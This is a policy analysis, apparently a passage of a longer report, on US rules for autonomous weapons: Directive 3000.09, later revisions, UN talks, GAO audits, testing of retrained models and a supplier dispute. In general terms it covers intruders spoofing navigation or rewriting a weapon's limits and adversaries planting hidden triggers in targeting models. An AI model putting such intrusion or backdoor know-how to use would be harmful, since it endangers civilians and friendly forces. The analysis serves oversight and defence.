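Suppose the US Army wants to field the small armed aircraft from the earlier example, and an operator limits it at launch to one attack on one type of radar vehicle inside a marked area. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, it is an autonomous weapon, so senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. If the aircraft can attack only a particular vehicle an operator has picked out, it is semi-autonomous and needs neither approval. The directive's cybersecurity and testing requirements apply in both cases.

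### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Department of Defense requires designers to give a weapon cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures in proportion to the harm that could follow if it attacked the wrong thing or if outsiders interfered with it. The armed services must test the weapon repeatedly against cyber-attack and hold realistic trials against an adversary who adapts and uses feasible countermeasures. Any AI in the weapon must also withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

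These requirements cover most of the attacks described earlier, but the directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum effort for testers who play the attacker. It leaves the thresholds for risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Test teams could therefore comply while differing widely in how strictly they test.

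Operators must have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither provision requires the switch to work through jamming. When a weapon is out of contact, the main protection is the rule, mentioned earlier, that it must stay within its time and area limits. An intruder who rewrites those limits removes that protection too.

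The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each attack. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the requirement does not mean that a human is in the loop. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

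Three officials review a new autonomous weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research before development, and the one for acquisition before fielding. Before fielding they have to verify, among other things, that:

- the security measures are in place
- the tests included possible adversary actions
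- engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour
- somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, its data and its use.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defensive weapons and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need. The general rules on cybersecurity and testing still apply, so a weapon with a waiver should still be tested, but the three senior officials do not check that it was.

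### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. It differs from the 2023 version in several ways that affect what an intruder could do.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not respond by attacking targets that no operator selected | No equivalent rule, but a weapon intended to have an autonomous mode does not count as semi-autonomous |
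| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed installations locally, or crewed platforms from on board | Also networked weapons located elsewhere, and those defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Outsiders | Designers must guard against losing control to unauthorised parties | Designers must guard against any interference by unauthorised parties |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | Has no such exception, though another paragraph still requires legal reviews |

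The 2012 rule on lost communications directly addressed a failure that any enemy with a jammer can cause. Testers had an obvious way to check compliance, which was to cut the link and see what the drone attacked. The 2023 version reaches a similar result less directly. A drone meant to choose its own targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review. But this depends on the makers intending that behaviour. A drone that turned to new targets because of poor design would have clearly broken the old rule, but testers must now catch it under the general requirement to minimise failures. The directive lists degraded communications as a cause of failure, so testers still have good reason to cut the link and see what happens.

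The change in where people must be is a clearer loosening of the rules. It can leave a supervisor with only a communications link for stopping the weapon. Neither version exempts weapons that select people as targets.

The newer wording on outsiders is an improvement, because someone who spoofs a drone's navigation interferes with the drone without taking control of it in the ordinary sense.

### What falls outside the directive

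The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons. It would apparently not cover a new version of the CAPTOR, a mine that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine, even though such a weapon would select its own target.

The directive's exclusion of unarmed platforms matters more for intrusion. If an intruder makes a reconnaissance drone report a friendly truck as an enemy radar, an operator could fire at the truck with a missile that has passed every test in the directive. General Pentagon cybersecurity rules still apply to the drone, but the directive's specific requirements on unintended attacks do not.

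Software that recommends targets raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the rules. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, members of a House subcommittee drafted language on AI that influences decisions about force, including AI for planning, developing targets and recommending attacks. A wider definition would close the gap in the truck example. It would also give the same few reviewers many more programs to review, and they might review each one less carefully.

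### Has the Pentagon revised the directive since?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the update has come out. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also for robust, controllable AI with rigorous testing, two aims that may conflict.

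The directive is now on a yearly revision cycle. CSIS describes this as its first fixed cycle, though the 2012 text already set a five-year deadline for reissuing it, cancelling it or certifying it as current. Yearly revision makes sense for security because methods of attack change faster than once in five years, but it also gives officials a chance each year to drop a safeguard that has become inconvenient.

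Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order that a hasty revision could help adversaries. American forces rely on bases and overflight rights in other countries, and a host government might withdraw them if an American autonomous weapon killed its civilians. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and how it was weighing the danger against speed. His letter contains no evidence that anyone has tried this. The reasoning is still sound, because an adversary would not need precise control of a weapon to provoke a crisis.

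Outsiders have few ways to check how the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through review, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still largely unforthcoming. Congress gets more information, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The Pentagon must also report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

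Congress may also write part of the policy into law. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would codify the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the phrase on its own, although it would still decide what "appropriate" means. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that by 17 November the House and Senate had not reconciled their bills, which expire if Congress does not finish them by 3 January 2027.

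### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The directive governs how the Pentagon develops and approves weapons, while a separate targeting doctrine describes how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change, and Bloomberg obtained the document. In Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person starting each action. The passages mentioned earlier, on AI starting actions and complete autonomy, come from a new chapter about the future.

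The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and it told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The latter statement need not contradict the doctrine, because the chapter describes a possible future rather than current practice. But it goes further than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons after review, so the Pentagon could change this practice without breaking its own rules. The statement also covers only AI, and a weapon using much older software can fire without a person's approval, as the Patriot did in 2003.

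The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and leaves commanders responsible for what their forces attack. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

The doctrine suggests that AI might compare data on a target from several platforms to check whether they agree, which could help against intrusion. In the truck example, a second drone's picture could show that the supposed radar was a truck. As with onboard sensors, the check works only if the sources are independent.

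### Security in the UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire autonomous weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, including cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing. The principle is not binding, and a state can comply with it without adopting any safeguards.

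The draft text of December 2025 was more specific about stopping a weapon but did not mention cybersecurity. It called for the ability to deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" a mechanism for the weapon to destroy or deactivate itself. Because of the "and/or", a state could satisfy the draft with a drone that destroys itself after 30 minutes, even if nobody can deactivate it before then.

That choice is defensible because a timer needs no link, so a jammer cannot block it and nobody can forge a command to it. But a timer only limits how long a corrupted weapon can act. A drone that reaches a friendly truck five minutes after launch does the same damage with a 30-minute timer as without one. An intruder who can change the software may also be able to change the timer. A text that asked for both the timer and the command wherever a link is practical, and for both to be protected against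 tampering, would deal with intrusion much better.

The convention's members met again from 16 to 20 November 2026. Luke Pollard, the British minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that Britain had joined a consensus to prepare a new instrument on how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons, according to UA.News, a Ukrainian outlet relaying UK Defence Journal. Under this mandate, governments will examine how existing law applies, what they must do to carry it out and whether it needs developing. They will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

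The mandate postpones the main disagreement. Before the meeting the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and more than 70 ready to start negotiating one. It put the opponents at about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Vesti, a Bulgarian news site relaying Newsweek, describes an American paper of 4 November that proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. The United States argued that:

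- the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons
- governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster
- a treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratified it
- autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.

Supporters of a treaty reply that without one, technology and battlefield practice will set the rules. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called on governments to adopt binding rules urgently. He wants them to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, as well as systems whose workings and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

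The American point about speed is strong against a treaty that names particular cybersecurity defences, because the list could be out of date before enough states had ratified it. The point is weaker against a treaty that requires results, such as a protected means of stopping the weapon, and leaves the engineering to each state. Either treaty would be difficult to verify, because letting foreign inspectors examine a weapon's software would also show them where to attack it.

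Britain used to hold that existing law was sufficient, so joining the consensus is a small shift. Pollard said people must be involved, to a degree that suits the context, when weapons that find, select and attack targets are in use. British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, and this wording would still allow that.

### What testers and auditors have found

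The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that between 2012 and 2017 Pentagon testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons then in development. In one test, two people gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control within a day. In another, the testers rebooted a system, and its operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed for no apparent reason. When a test team returned to one system, its developers had corrected only one of 20 known vulnerabilities. Some officials thought their systems were secure and dismissed test results as unrealistic.

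These findings are old and concern weapons in general, but an operator used to unexplained crashes would have the same trouble with an autonomous drone, and would probably have less information to work with. The uncorrected flaws also show that testing improves security only if someone then fixes the problems it finds.

GAO's review of 14 October 2026 is closer to the subject but did not test any system's defences. It surveyed ten officials, each working on one of ten AI weapons or tools, out of more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

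| What the officials reported | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The six teams that had identified risks may be more reassuring than the four that had not, since every system used in war carries some risk and those four may not have looked for it. The answers about monitoring are more worrying. If a corrupted model works normally in tests, its faults may appear only in use, and people will notice them only if they are monitoring it. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, but senior reviewers of an autonomous weapon must verify that a monitoring regime is in place before the weapon is fielded. Some of the ten projects were at an early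 stage, and the survey included tools that are not weapons, so these answers do not show that anyone broke the directive.

Ten projects are also too few to estimate a rate for 300. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The staffing figures do not depend on a sample. The division that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

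Protection for older weapons is also years away. The Pentagon aims to begin extending "zero trust" security to weapon systems in 2030, according to UA.News' *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons*, which relays Defense News. Under zero trust, a network checks every request, even from devices already inside it. The Pentagon's office networks have a 2027 deadline. A US Coast Guard official said part of the difficulty is that certifying a gun system takes 15 years and some hardware changes require opening a ship's hull.

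### Why one approval is not enough

Certification works best for systems that stay the same, but onboard AI changes often because armies have to retrain the models as the enemy changes its vehicles, camouflage and decoys. Ukrainian researchers estimated that Russia can alter its drones every two or three months.

The directive requires testing after changes, but its method suits ordinary software better than a neural network. Testers look for new "operating states", such as searching or attacking, and for changes in how the weapon moves between them. Retraining a model may change which objects the aircraft recognises as targets without changing any of these. Under the 2023 version, testers must also look for "other relevant changes", which should include a new model, but the directive does not explain how to find out what the model has learnt.

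The number of trials is a problem in itself. Suppose the army wants to be 95% confident that the aircraft mistakes fewer than one friendly truck in 1,000 for a radar. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If the aircraft misidentifies one truck in 1,000, it has about a 5% chance of getting 3,000 in a row right. It would therefore have to identify about 3,000 trucks without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below that limit. For a limit of one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000. If the army retrains the model every two months and repeats the smaller test each time, it needs about 18,000 trials a year for this one kind of mistake.

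Simulation and recorded video can supply many of those trials cheaply, but the experiments with printed patterns showed that both miss some of what happens outdoors. The calculation also assumes that the trucks in the test resemble those in the war. An adversary who has put a hidden trigger in the model can make that assumption false, so the army also needs a red team to look for triggers.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that senior officials approved. One retrained model may not count as a substantial change, but after twenty small updates the weapon could be quite unlike the approved version. Officials could catch this by comparing each new version with the one they approved rather than the previous one.

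Shared measures would make such comparisons easier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* found that the Pentagon lacks standard AI safety benchmarks, especially for systems that adapt. The June 2026 order required defence and intelligence officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days. Software may also start to change faster. Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted development took effect in September 2026, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

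Slow approval also weakens security, because a known flaw remains until the repair is approved. The separate compartments described earlier could ease this conflict. The army could test the compartment that releases the weapon very thoroughly and change it rarely, while putting AI models through quicker, mostly automated tests.

### Pressure for speed

Recent Pentagon policy favours faster fielding. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems, some of which are weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials will grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

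Much of this is sensible, since a second team repeating the same checklist will seldom find anything new, and a base without defences is also in danger. But if the first review missed a flaw, every unit that relies on that review inherits the flaw, and an enemy needs to find it only once. Reusing results is safest for questions with stable answers, such as whether a gun's mounting is strong enough. It is riskier for cybersecurity, where an unchanged system may become vulnerable because somebody has learnt a new way to attack it.

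Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and its planners are working to deadlines only weeks apart, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the Pentagon plans to use competitions, exercises and performance in combat to decide which drones to buy in large numbers, and will not count any system as ready "on paper".

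Combat is a good test of whether a drone flies, finds targets and survives jamming, but it does little to show whether an enemy has found a security flaw. An enemy who finds one in a drone that the Pentagon has bought in small numbers may gain more by waiting to exploit it until the Pentagon has bought thousands. Exercises could fill this gap if a red team with real access to the software took part and its results affected which drones the Pentagon bought.

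### Suppliers who can change the model

A company that supplies an AI model may be able to alter or withdraw it later. This became a legal question in 2026 in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said today's most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted access and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

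On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. It adds that in August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That ruling was about retaliation, so it does not settle whether a supplier's access is dangerous. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

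The general concern is reasonable and applies to any supplier that can change software after delivery, whatever its views on autonomous weapons. An intruder who broke into such a supplier could use the same access, as the attack on the servers for Russia's "1001" firmware suggests. The June 2026 order therefore told agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify a mission-critical AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

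Technical controls would protect against intruders better than a contract, which does not keep them out. For example, weapons could accept only models that the government had tested and signed with its own key. The Pentagon would then have to test every fix, even an urgent one, before its weapons could use it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon, so for now this question mostly concerns the smaller models and other software that drone makers supply.
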